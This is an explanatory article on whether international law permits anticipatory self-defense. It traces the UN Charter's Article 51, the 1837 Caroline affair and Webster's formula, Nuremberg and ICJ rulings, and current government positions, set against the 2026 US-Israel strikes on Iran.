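# Anticipatory self-defense in international law

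## What does international law say about using force?

Anticipatory self-defense is a state's use of force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about whether international law permits it and, if so, how close the attack must be. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) recounts that American officials gave shifting reasons for the campaign, including self-defense against Iran's nuclear program, strike capabilities and proxy groups. Judging such a claim requires understanding the general rules on force first, because anticipatory self-defense, if it is lawful at all, relies on a broad reading of an exception to the ban on using force.

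### The ban and what it covers

States began to put legal limits on going to war only in the early twentieth century. A convention of 1907 restricted the use of force to collect debts, and in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 the parties renounced war as an instrument of policy. The Charter of the United Nations, the treaty that founded the organization in 1945, goes further. Under Article 2(4), UN members "shall refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force", which includes fighting that nobody calls a war. The ban covers force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" and force "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations".

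Force that kills people or does more than trivial damage to property is within the ban. A government would have a weak argument that a short raid falls outside it because the raid moves no border and topples no government. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), in which an international group of experts restated this area of law after six years of work, treats the words about territory and independence as an illustration that the ban's drafters added to reassure states.

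Nobody has produced a complete definition of force, but state practice settles some cases. Economic pressure, even an oil embargo, does not count as force. Neither does a spy flight by itself; when the Soviet Union called American overflights aggression in 1960, most other members of the UN Security Council disagreed. A missile that misses its target can count, as can arming and training rebels in another country, but an accident does not.

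### Self-defense

Article 51 contains the exception on which every later argument depends. Under that article, nothing in the Charter takes away the "inherent right" of UN members to defend themselves, individually or collectively, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. A state does not need permission beforehand. It initially judges for itself whether it is under attack, and the Council usually becomes involved only after the fighting has started. Whether the words "if an armed attack occurs" rule out all earlier force has been disputed since the Charter was adopted.

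The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, ruled in 1986 that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. The case concerned Nicaragua's complaint about American military activity and support for rebels there. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the scale and effects match those of an attack by a regular army. A mere frontier incident is not an armed attack, and neither is giving rebels weapons, though that may well be unlawful.

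A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States disagrees, holding that self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force. Graham lists Germany, France and Finland among the governments that agree with the Court. The disagreement matters most in practice for small incidents, but it also affects anticipatory claims because, on the Court's view, the expected attack must itself be grave.

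Collective self-defense in Article 51 means that other states may help defend a victim. The Court held in 1986 that the victim must both declare that it is under attack and ask for help. Graham's manual expresses doubt that a formal declaration is needed, but its drafters found no instance of collective self-defense without a prior request.

### Authorization and consent

A state that faces no attack can still use force lawfully if the Security Council authorizes it. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council may find that there is a "threat to the peace", and under Article 42 it may then take or authorize military action without waiting for an attack. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, therefore treats preventive force as uncontroversially lawful when the Council authorizes it, although lawyers argue bitterly about states that act alone.

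The Security Council's voting rules can prevent it from taking enforcement action. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to abstain from votes on recommendations for settling the dispute peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself or a friendly state.

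When a government invites foreign troops to fight rebels on its own soil, the foreign state is not using force against the host state, so the ban does not apply. Self-defense and Council authorization, by contrast, justify force against a state that objects. The host state's consent must be clear and freely given, it must come from the government and not from a rebel group, and the government can withdraw it at any time. Strict conditions are needed because a state can use a claimed invitation to justify an invasion. Iraq said in 1990 that a "Free Provisional Government of Kuwait" had invited its invasion, and the Soviet Union made a similar claim about Hungary in 1956.

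Some states and lawyers would add further grounds for using force. Graham's manual accepts the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad. The United Kingdom and a few others support humanitarian intervention, meaning force to stop a government from killing its own people, but D'Alessandra reports that under the prevailing view it needs the Council's authorization.

### Who makes this law, and who applies it

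International law has no legislature. Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute directs the Court to apply treaties and custom, which it describes as "a general practice accepted as law". Customary international law therefore depends on what states generally do and on their belief that the law requires or allows it. This gives unusual weight to what governments say. A state's explanation for a strike, and other states' protests or approval, are evidence of what the rule is and may in time change it. Scholars' writings are only a subsidiary aid in identifying the law.

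The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the ban on force is a rule of custom as well as of the UN Charter, so it would bind even a state that never joined the UN. Its core is also a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can set aside. A group of states could not, for example, justify attacking an outsider by signing a treaty that allowed it. Defensive alliances such as NATO do not conflict with this norm because it includes the right of self-defense.

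According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, the Court can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have voluntarily accepted its jurisdiction. Its judgments bind only the parties. Graham counts five major decisions by the Court on the resort to force, typically with the judges divided. In the Nicaragua case, neither side argued about an attack that had not yet happened, and the judges expressly took no view on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack.

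### Unlawful, though nobody punishes it

A state can break this law and never face a judge. In *Legality of Use of Force* (2004), which grew out of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, the International Court of Justice decided that it had no jurisdiction and so could make no finding on the bombing. It added that states remain responsible for acts that violate the rights of others, whether or not the Court has jurisdiction.

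Winning in court may not help much either. Appelbaum and Wippman (1986), in *Nicaragua v. US*, called the judgment against the United States a definitive ruling that no state, however powerful, may use armed force to change another's political structure. But if the losing side ignores a judgment, the Charter lets the winner turn to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Criminal trials are even rarer. No international tribunal has prosecuted anyone for the crime of aggression since those at Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War, and the International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of non-member states for it.

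An unlawful use of force still has legal consequences. The responsible state must stop, must not repeat the act and must make reparation. If the breach is serious, other states must not assist that state or recognize its gains. Most important for a state considering a first strike, legality also determines whether the target may respond with force. There is no right of self-defense against lawful self-defense, but an unlawful first strike, even one based on a mistake about the threat or the law, can itself be an armed attack. The target may then respond with force and call on its allies to help.

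### Going to war and fighting it

All these rules concern the resort to force, which lawyers call *jus ad bellum*. A separate body of law, *jus in bello* or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct during the fighting, such as the choice of targets and the treatment of prisoners. The two apply independently, so a state with a valid claim of self-defense can still commit war crimes, and an illegal strike remains illegal even if it is carefully targeted. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties on conduct in war, apply whenever hostilities break out between states that are party to them, whatever the governments call it. Some American officials insisted in 2026 that the Iran campaign was not a "war" under United States law. As D’Alessandra points out, that has no bearing on whether the Conventions apply, and it does not determine whether launching the campaign was lawful.

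### Necessity, proportionality and the duty to report

A state acting in self-defense may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. These two limits come from customary law, since Article 51 mentions neither. Lawyers often trace both to an American diplomatic note about the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837.

Necessity means that a state may use force only if it has no real opportunity to stop the attack by other means. Retaliation fails this test because the attack is already over. In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it was defending El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua supported. The Court found no necessity, because the US measures began to take effect months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. A response must be reasonably prompt, a requirement lawyers call immediacy, but a defender may take time to negotiate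 or assemble its forces while an attack or occupation continues. Immediacy is easily confused with imminence, which concerns attacks that have not yet happened.

Proportionality limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. The defender need not use the same kind or amount of force as the attacker, so a state may answer missiles with a cyber operation. In 2005, the Court remarked that Uganda's seizure of towns and airports in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, hundreds of kilometers from the border, did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids Uganda had cited to justify its operations. According to Graham's manual, however, an attack can be so large that the proper response is to demand unconditional surrender, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

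Both limits are harder to apply before an attack than after one, because the defender has to estimate what would stop an attack that has not happened, and diplomacy may still have time to work. Deeks notes that the difference is not absolute, since even a state that has already been attacked must predict that its attacker will strike again. But that state has seen proof that its enemy is willing to attack.

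Finally, the text of Article 51 requires a state to report its measures "immediately" to the Security Council, which it does in an Article 51 letter. Sources disagree somewhat about how much the letter must contain. D'Alessandra reads the duty as requiring a compelling legal justification. Graham's manual, based on the letters states send, finds that a brief letter is enough if it explains that the state believes it is responding to an armed attack. Failing to report does not make lawful self-defense unlawful, but the Court said in 1986 that a missing report may indicate that the state was not convinced it was acting in self-defense. The letters are also among the best evidence of what governments think the law allows.

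### Four kinds of force on one timeline

Claims of self-defense differ in how far the attack has progressed when the defender acts. The table lists them from the latest stage of the attack to the earliest.

| Kind of force | Where the attack stands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an attack | It has struck | Kuwait resists Iraq's invasion in 1990 |
| Interception | The attacker has launched it, but it has done no harm yet | A state shoots down a missile in flight |
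| Anticipatory self-defense | It has not begun but is imminent | Israel strikes Egypt's air force in 1967 as Egyptian forces mass on the border |
| Preventive force | It may come one day, at no known time | Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 |

The cases in the first two rows raise few legal problems. Under Graham's manual, an attack counts as having occurred once the attacker has set in motion conduct that will end in harm, so a state need not wait for the missile to land. The manual notes that there is state practice in favor of anticipatory self-defense, but no agreement on what "imminent" means. It describes force against a threat that is not imminent as unlawful. A number of scholars cite the 1967 strike as an example of anticipatory self-defense, whereas many governments condemned the raid on Osirak, partly because they saw no tangible threat of attack from Iraq's nuclear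 program.

Writers disagree about these terms more than the table suggests. Deeks adds a "pre-emptive" category between the last two rows, for force against a particular, tangible course of action that the defender believes will shortly become an attack. Graham's manual uses the same word for force against threats that are not imminent. In Deeks's middle category, which includes a strike on a weapons store whose contents are about to go to a terrorist group, the threat may or may not count as imminent, depending on how strictly one interprets the term.

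Few now argue that a state must wait to be attacked before using force, and few defend using force against a threat that might arise at some indefinite time. A government that strikes first will therefore disagree with its critics about whether an attack was imminent. States have never agreed on what makes an attack imminent, and the answer depends on the adversary's plans, which the striking state usually infers from intelligence that others cannot check.

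## What test came out of the Caroline affair?

Lawyers who argue about imminence usually start from a sentence that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote to a British diplomat in 1841. He was complaining about a raid in which British forces had crossed into New York and burned an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. Britain came to accept his wording, but the two countries never agreed on whether the raid satisfied it.

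### The raid at Schlosser

In December 1837, a rebellion against the colonial government of Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, quickly failed. Some of the rebels fled to New York, gathered American volunteers and on December 16 occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, described what followed in an 1842 letter, published in *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848). He wrote that by December 29 several hundred men on the island had twelve cannon and were firing at people on the Canadian shore, while an American militia regiment on a neighboring island watched without interfering.

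The *Caroline* carried men and supplies to Navy Island. In *Impasse*, Forcese describes a sworn statement that the British obtained from an American they captured in the raid. The witness said the ship's watch had told the crew to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men the next day. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, wrote in a letter printed by the U.S. Senate in 1843 that the purpose of the raid was to capture the boat, which would cut off reinforcements and supplies and leave the force on the island without a way to cross to the Canadian mainland.

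On the night of December 29, Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy led a party of volunteers across the river in small boats. They expected to find the *Caroline* at Navy Island, on British territory, but found her at a wharf at Schlosser, New York. They boarded her and drove those on board ashore. The current was too strong for them to tow her home, so they set her on fire and let her drift. She sank a mile or two above Niagara Falls, though many histories describe her going over them. In *The case of Alexander McLeod*, Watt (1931) corrected this and several other errors, concluding that the evidence proved only one death, that of an American named Amos Durfee.

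### The arrest of Alexander McLeod

The American government asked for an explanation within days and formally demanded redress in May 1838. Palmerston took more than three years to answer. The dispute might have lapsed, but in November 1840 New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a deputy sheriff from Upper Canada, and charged him with murder and arson for his supposed part in the raid.

Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded McLeod's release. He argued that the raid had been a public act of the British authorities, so no individual could answer for it in a foreign court. London instructed Fox to leave Washington if New York executed McLeod, and Watt reports that many Americans expected war to follow. Webster accepted Fox's legal argument but had no power to free a state prisoner, and New York's supreme court refused to release McLeod. A jury in Utica acquitted him in October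 1841 after twenty minutes, and Watt concludes that he had been five or six miles away during the raid. Congress later let federal judges free foreigners held by a U.S. state for acts done under their own government's authority.

McLeod's case matters to the law of self-defense because it made Britain take formal responsibility for the raid. The murder charge against him became a dispute between two states, and Britain had to justify its actions. Webster held that McLeod could be immune from trial even if the raid was, as the United States maintained, an unjustifiable invasion.

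### Webster's formula

Webster set out the American position in a letter to Fox on April 24, 1841. He wrote that states have a right of self-defense, and that its extent depends on the circumstances of each case. But only "a clear and absolute necessity" could justify hostile acts inside the territory of a country at peace. Britain would have to prove a "necessity of self-defense, instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means," with "no moment for deliberation."

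The next sentence of the letter, which later writers often leave out, adds a condition. Even if the Canadian authorities had needed to enter the United States, Britain would have to show that they did "nothing unreasonable or excessive." An act justified by necessity must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it."

Webster then listed what Britain would have to prove about the *Caroline*, and his list gives the phrases a practical meaning:

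- **Time.** "Instant" and "no moment for deliberation" mean that the defender could not wait. Britain had to show that the raiders could not even have waited for daylight.
- **Alternatives.** "No choice of means" requires that nothing milder would have worked. A warning to the people on board must have been impracticable or useless.
- **Gravity.** Webster did not explain "overwhelming" separately. In context, it suggests a danger serious enough to outweigh the respect a state owes to its neighbor's territory.
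- **Restraint.** The force must not exceed the need. Britain had to show that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough, that the raiders could not have tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that they had to attack while unarmed men were asleep on board.

The state that had used force therefore bore the burden of proof. A raid that passed the first half of the test because the danger was real could still fail the second if the attackers did more than the danger required.

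In *The Law of the Day*, Craig Forcese sorts Webster's phrases under the modern headings of necessity, proportionality and imminence. He calls the formula "an act of synthesis" that drew on established ideas. The headings are useful, but the formula does not contain the words "imminence" or "proportionality".

### What Ashburton conceded

A new British government sent Ashburton to Washington in 1842 to settle several disputes, chiefly over the border of Maine. On July 28 he wrote to Webster that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles" that applied to the *Caroline*. He repeated Webster's formula and argued that the raid met it because the rebels' cannon were already firing, protests had achieved nothing, and the commander in Canada had no reason to expect help from the American authorities.

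Ashburton also defended the raiders' conduct. He wrote that they attacked at night because the fewest people were likely to die then, and that they drew the burning boat into the stream to protect the people of Schlosser. He argued less convincingly that the officer in charge had no time to deliberate, because he did not discover that the *Caroline* was on the American side until he rounded the island. That may explain the decision to enter American territory, but Drew's superiors had planned the attack on the boat beforehand.

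Britain conceded that its forces had violated American territory, which Ashburton called "a most serious fact", and he regretted that it had not explained and apologized at once. Watt describes this as virtually granting the redress the United States had sought. Ashburton was more guarded in the letter itself, where he offered no payment and maintained that the justification was as strong as in any such case.

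Webster replied on August 6 that the governments now disagreed only on whether the facts showed the necessity he had described. President John Tyler accepted Ashburton's assurances and dropped the complaint. Nobody decided whether the raid was lawful. Forcese notes in *The Merits of the Case* that people at the time often divided along national lines. He also cites a late twentieth-century historian who thought the raid "hardly met the requirements" of Webster's note.

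### How the letter became a legal test

The Nuremberg tribunal relied on the formula a century later, when it tried Germany's leaders after the Second World War. The defense argued that Germany had invaded neutral Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. In *Remembering the Caroline*, Forcese writes that the Norwegian case led to the first thorough postwar treatment of self-defense.

The judges took the formula from Moore's *Digest of International Law*, an American reference work, and slightly changed its wording. According to a United Nations history of the law on aggression, they held that "preventive action in foreign territory" is justified only by a necessity of the kind Webster described. (By "preventive" they meant all force used before an attack, including what is here called anticipatory self-defense.) They then looked at why Germany had acted. Germany had begun planning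 in October 1939, with the aim of gaining bases for attacking Britain and France. The judges found that the plans were made at most to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date," rather than to stop an imminent landing.

Captured documents showed that the Allies did have a definite plan to occupy Norwegian ports, though it was much less advanced than Germany's. The judges still rejected the defense because the Allied plan had not caused the invasion.

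The defense also argued that Germany alone could decide whether it needed to act, since many states had reserved that judgment when they signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The Tribunal disagreed. A state may have to make the first decision itself, but whether its action was defensive "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if the law is to be enforced.

The judges at Nuremberg gave Webster's words some judicial authority, which they had lacked. But the judges used the formula to reject a claim, so they never had to approve a strike that satisfied it, and they were judging events of 1940, before the UN Charter existed. Maleeka Bokhari and Sailesh Mehta, two barristers writing in the Law Gazette about the 2026 strikes on Iran, point out that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly endorsed necessity and proportionality without naming the *Caroline*.

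### Reasons to doubt the precedent

In 1837, states could lawfully go to war. In March 1841, Webster told the US attorney general that the attack on the *Caroline* "may justify reprisals, or even general war" if the American government so chose. His formula therefore concerned when a state could enter a peaceful neighbor's territory without wronging it, rather than an exception to a general ban on force. Forcese warns in *The Law of the Day* against judging the raid by modern law, and similar caution is needed when a modern government uses the formula to justify a strike. The Nuremberg judgment partly resolves this problem, since Germany had renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact and the judges used Webster's words to mark the limits of the self-defense that remained.

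The facts are also an awkward precedent for striking first, because the rebels had invaded Canadian territory almost two weeks before the raid and were firing their guns. In the letter printed by the U.S. Senate, Palmerston based the British case on that invasion. The raid did have a forward-looking purpose, since the *Caroline* was not itself shelling anyone and the British wanted to stop it from bringing more men. But preventing reinforcements from joining an attack is much easier to justify than starting the fighting. The invaders were also private persons whom the American government disowned, which is why the affair still comes up in disputes about force against armed groups abroad. It offers less support to a state that attacks another government in peacetime.

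The formula comes from diplomatic letters, not a ruling. Webster represented the complaining state and had reason to set a demanding standard. Ashburton could easily accept it because he insisted that Britain had met it, and he had a larger settlement to protect. He also warned that it was "neither easy nor safe" to define the limits of a plea of necessity. The letters are still evidence of customary law, but an exchange between two governments does not establish a general practice, so the formula's authority today depends more on its later adoption by states and courts than on the letters themselves.

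### Is the test really about imminence?

Thomas Oakley, a retired US Army lawyer, accepts the *Caroline* as the governing standard but thinks most people misread it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), he blamed a "flawed reading" of the correspondence for the belief that a state may act only against an imminent attack. In his view, the real requirement is necessity, and imminence is just one factor in judging it. A more distant danger might therefore call for force now, even though an imminent border skirmish might not.

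Oakley restated the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), where he set three conditions for using force:

1. A state or other actor must threaten or commit an armed attack, or measures equivalent to one.
2. Alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable.
3. Reliable intelligence must show that the state needs to use force now to protect its "national security interests".

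The third condition allows for what Oakley calls a "last chance" scenario. Suppose an adversary is building weapons so quickly that attacking it will soon bring unacceptable losses. No strike is imminent, but the opportunity to stop the adversary is about to disappear. Oakley argues that immediate force may then be necessary, and he openly describes this as the logic of preventive self-defense.

Webster's wording gives Oakley some support. In the formula, "instant" describes the necessity, not the attack. A government whose last opportunity to act ends tonight could say its need to act is instant even if the danger is years away. His second condition also follows naturally from "no choice of means".

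The rest of the letter makes this reading hard to defend. Webster asked why the raiders could not wait a few hours for daylight, and he demanded a necessity that was "present and inevitable". A campaign against a weapons program normally follows months of planning, and Oakley's evidence that alternatives have failed is a long record of broken agreements. A government that can cite such a record has had time to deliberate. Webster also wrote of self-defense, which is narrower than "national security interests".

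The Nuremberg judgment is a further difficulty for last-chance arguments. Germany could have argued that it was losing its chance to keep the Allies out of Norway, and the Allied plans would have given that argument some support. The judges nevertheless distinguished an imminent Allied landing from an Allied occupation at some future date. They also found that Germany's real aim was to gain bases, so the case does not rule out every last-chance argument. But it is the best-known judicial use of the Caroline formula, and the judges treated the timing of the expected attack as part of the test.

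In his letter, Webster required urgency as well as necessity, but he did not specify how many hours or days away an attack must be before a state may use force. Some opponents of Oakley's view attribute a more precise limit to the *Caroline* standard. Bokhari and Mehta write in the Law Gazette that it requires a threat to be "within a few hours or a day". Many modern lawyers weigh several factors besides time.

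## Does Article 51 allow force before an armed attack?

Webster's formula is older than the UN Charter's ban on force, so a modern government can rely on it only if the right he described survived the Charter. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers stress "if an armed attack occurs" and conclude that an attack must have begun before a state may use force. Others stress "inherent right" and conclude that states kept whatever right they had before 1945 to forestall an imminent attack. Most writers on both sides think force against a threat that is not yet imminent needs the Security Council's approval, so they disagree mainly about imminent attacks.

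### The restrictive reading

The argument begins with the ordinary meaning of Article 51's words, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires. An attack that someone is still planning has not occurred. Articles 2(4) and 39 also mention threats, while Article 51 mentions only an armed attack, which suggests that the drafters left threats out deliberately. On this reading, states may act on their own against an attack but must take threats to the Security Council.

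The French text, which is equally authoritative, applies when a member "est l'objet d'une agression armée" (is the object of armed aggression). It is hard to describe a state as the object of an aggression that has not begun. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has used to explain what an armed attack is, likewise describes aggression as the use of armed force.

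The Charter's purpose also supports a strict reading. Its founders wanted to take decisions about war away from individual governments, and even under Article 51 a state may defend itself only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Other governments can usually see an attack, but a forecast of one depends on the judgment of the state that wants to strike. In *Preventívny útok*, the Slovak lawyer Peter Lysina (2026) argues that the threshold is deliberately high to stop states from stretching self-defense to cover distant dangers. He thinks hypersonic missiles and other fast weapons make a strict reading more necessary because they increase the risk of mistaken or abusive first strikes. However, Lysina is arguing against preventive force, and he acknowledges that Article 51 does not address an imminent attack.

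Finally, restrictive lawyers say that exceptions to a general ban should be read narrowly, especially when the ban is a peremptory norm. Anosh Naderi takes this furthest in *Weapons of Legal Justification* (2026), an article on Israel's strikes against Iran in June 2025. Naderi argues that all force before an actual attack, whether anticipatory or preventive, is unlawful, and that a unilateral right to use it would erode both the ban and the UN's system of collective security.

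### The permissive reading

Permissive lawyers point out that under Article 51, nothing in the Charter "shall impair" the "inherent" right of self-defense, which implies that the right already existed. The International Court of Justice agreed on this point in paragraph 176 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, writing that Article 51 makes sense only if there is a "natural" or "inherent" right of self-defense, that this right must come from custom, and that custom continues to exist alongside the Charter. Permissive lawyers argue that if custom before 1945 allowed a state to forestall an imminent attack, it still does. They read "if an armed attack occurs" as describing the most important case for self-defense, and note that the drafters did not write "if, and only if".

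The drafting history also supports this reading. The Kellogg-Briand Pact had no clause on self-defense, because its American negotiators considered the right "implicit in every treaty". The first draft of the Charter also omitted such a clause. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the committee that wrote the ban on force reported that "the use of arms in legitimate self-defense remains admitted and unimpaired".

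Article 51 came from a different committee, which was working on regional organizations. Latin American governments had just concluded a mutual defense agreement, the Act of Chapultepec, and wanted to ensure that the Security Council could not take away their right to defend one another. Graham, whose manual recounts these negotiations, finds no sign in the conference sessions that delegates discussed narrowing the customary right or banning anticipatory self-defense. It would be strange for states to have given up part of an old right without debate, in a clause meant to reassure allies.

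Permissive lawyers also argue that it is absurd to make a government wait to be attacked while enemy forces move into position. A nuclear first strike might leave nothing to defend. This argument has some legal basis, since the Vienna Convention lets interpreters rely on the drafting history if the ordinary meaning would produce a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result. Officials saw the problem as early as 1946. Graham quotes an American report from that year on the control of atomic energy, according to which "armed attack" should now include certain steps before the dropping of an atomic bomb. That December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission told the Security Council that a state might violate atomic controls so gravely that others would gain the right of self-defense.

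### How each side answers the other

Even if Article 51 preserved customary law as it stood in 1945, that law may have included little right to strike first. According to Graham's manual, self-defense had no fixed definition between the world wars, but states tended to invoke it after an attack or invasion and had moved away from older ideas of preventive war. The ICJ wrote in paragraph 176 that the Charter had "confirmed and influenced" the customary right, so the word "inherent" does not fix the law as it stood in 1945. If Article 51 left the old right unchanged, its reference to an armed attack seems to have no function. Lawyers who read the article permissively can answer that the phrase covered an attack on an ally, which was the Latin American governments' concern.

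Lawyers who read Article 51 restrictively have their own evidence from San Francisco, in the private minutes of the American delegation. When a colleague objected that the draft limited self-defense to cases of armed attack, the delegate Harold Stassen replied that the limit was intentional. Graham's manual discounts these discussions because a treaty's preparatory work normally has to have been accessible to all the original parties, as an arbitral tribunal held in 1980. That objection is legally sound, but the minutes still make it hard to argue that the wording was accidental, because the delegation of a leading power noticed the limit and approved of it.

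The restrictive reading is less absurd than critics charge, because it can still let a state intercept an attack that is already under way. Before that point, a threatened state can mobilize, disperse its forces and go to the Security Council. The American report of 1946 may also support this reading, since redefining "armed attack" would have had little purpose if the Charter was already thought to allow force against preparations. But interception can come too late against some weapons, and a veto can stop the Council from acting. Restrictive lawyers have to accept that their rule leaves some states in serious danger, but they defend it as necessary to prevent wars that begin by mistake or on a pretext.

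The argument that exceptions should be read narrowly is less persuasive. The ban on force has always left room for self-defense, so calling self-defense an exception does not show how far it extends. The ban's peremptory status does not show this either, because the peremptory norm itself includes the right of self-defense.

The restrictive reading fits the wording better, because the permissive reading has to treat a plain condition as a mere example. The conference record is more evenly balanced, since delegates did not openly abolish or keep anticipatory self-defense. This makes the parties' later conduct more important. The Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consider it if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means.

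### What the International Court of Justice left open

In the Nicaragua case, the Court wrote in paragraph 194 that it "expresses no view" on whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack, because neither party had raised the issue. In paragraph 195, it added that a state exercising individual self-defense must have been "the victim of an armed attack". The judges very probably did not mean this to settle the question they had just expressly left open, although Naderi cites it as proof that the Court limits self-defense to actual attacks.

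The International Court of Justice came closer to deciding the issue in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), where it ruled against Uganda. Uganda insisted that its 1998 operation responded to rebel raids, not to an anticipated attack. The court therefore repeated, in paragraph 143, that it took no view on whether a state may use force against an imminent attack.

The judges also noted that a Ugandan high command document setting out the army's aims did not mention any armed attack by the Congo. It listed five objectives, including preventing attacks by "genocidal elements" and keeping Sudan from using Congolese territory to destabilize Uganda. Only one concerned acts that had already taken place. The judges called these security needs "essentially preventative".

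The Court rejected Uganda's self-defense claim on another ground. It found in paragraphs 146 and 147 that the rebels' raids were not attributable to the Congolese government, so Uganda had no right of self-defense against the Congo. In paragraph 148, it added that Article 51 justifies force "only within the strict confines there laid down" and does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond those limits. The judges wrote that a worried state has other means, in particular recourse to the Security Council.

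Paragraph 148 counts heavily against preventive force. It gives much less guidance on imminent attacks, because lawyers disagree about where the "strict confines" lie. Naderi also relies on the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, in which the Court required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack against it. There too, the judges were assessing a claim that an attack had already happened.

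Uganda's army wrote about prevention, but its lawyers argued only from past attacks, probably because they expected an anticipatory claim to fail. Their choice is informative because, as the Court explained in paragraph 186 of the Nicaragua judgment, a state confirms a rule when it seems to break it but defends itself by invoking an exception.

### The UN reports of 2004 and 2005

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq divided the UN's members, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked sixteen prominent figures from around the world to review the organization's approach to security. In 2004 this group, the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, called the language of Article 51 "restrictive" but concluded that "long established international law" lets a threatened state act if an attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The Panel supported this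 conclusion with the work of only three scholars in an annotated version of its report.

The Panel rejected unilateral force against threats that are not imminent, such as a hostile state's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. It acknowledged the argument that waiting is too risky when terrorists might have a nuclear bomb, but answered that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refuses, the Panel reasoned, there is still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for asking the Council again, because the threat is not imminent. The Panel thought any other rule would be too dangerous to world order, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

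To help the Council decide, the Panel proposed five tests:

- whether the threat is serious enough to justify force
- whether the main purpose is to stop that threat
- whether every peaceful option has been explored
- whether the planned force is the minimum necessary
- whether acting is likely to turn out no worse than doing nothing

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, the American government had hoped the Panel would read Article 51 more broadly and feared it would read it more narrowly. The Panel did neither. An essay published by the Hoover Institution attacked the Panel's report as too strict. It argued that governments care more about how grave and how likely a threat is than about whether it is imminent, and that no responsible official who knew of a planned nuclear strike would wait. Officials may well behave this way, but that does not show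 that Article 51 permits it.

In his own report in March 2005, Annan wrote that imminent threats "are fully covered by Article 51", while latent ones are for the Security Council to address (Annan, 2005, *Excerpt of Kofi Annan's Report on UN Reform*). He reached the same conclusion as the Panel, but his reasoning was bolder because he read the permission into the article itself, whereas the Panel had relied on older law to soften a restrictive text.

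Many governments disagreed. The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of more than a hundred mostly developing states, including India, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Iran. In February 2005, it replied to the Panel that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. Lawyers usually understand this as a rejection of anticipatory self-defense. The Panel had also opposed any "rewriting or reinterpretation" of the article, but because it believed that the law already allowed force against an imminent attack.

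At a summit that September, the UN's members declared that the Charter's provisions were sufficient to deal with the full range of threats. Both sides could accept that sentence, so it did not settle whether Article 51 allows force before an armed attack.

### Where governments stand

Graham's manual cites government documents on force before an attack. The table sets them beside the Non-Aligned Movement's statement.

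| Government or group | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Aligned Movement | Comments on the High-level Panel, 2005 | Article 51 is restrictive and applies if an armed attack occurs |
| Germany | Paper on cyber operations, 2021 | No force against an attacker who has not yet initiated the attack |
| France | Paper on cyber operations, 2021 | Force allowed in exceptional cases if an attack is imminent, certain and serious enough; no preventive force |
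| Australia | Lecture by the attorney general, 2017 | Force allowed if the attacker is clearly committed and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself; no force against threats that are not imminent |
| United Kingdom | Speech by the attorney general, 2017 | Force allowed against imminent attacks by armed groups, with several factors deciding what is imminent |
| United States | Article by the State Department's legal adviser, 2016 | Much the same factors as the United Kingdom, again for armed groups |
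| Turkey | Letters to the UN, 2015 | Cited an "imminent threat" from the Islamic State group |

Counting the governments that use the word "imminent" would be misleading. Germany says an attack must be imminent, but by that it means the attacker has already set it in motion and only the harm is still to come. The documents also deal mostly with cyberattacks or armed groups. A government that accepts a drone strike on a terrorist who is about to attack may not accept an air campaign against another state's military.

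The list is also heavily Western. Naderi argues that Western scholars and military manuals cite one another uncritically, and that this "snowball effect" creates the false appearance of a new customary rule. Graham's manual is open to that criticism because its twelve experts came from Israel, North America and Western Europe, and the national documents it cites in support of anticipatory self-defense come from NATO members and Australia. However, its drafters were fairly cautious and acknowledged that states have reached no consensus that anticipatory self-defense is lawful.

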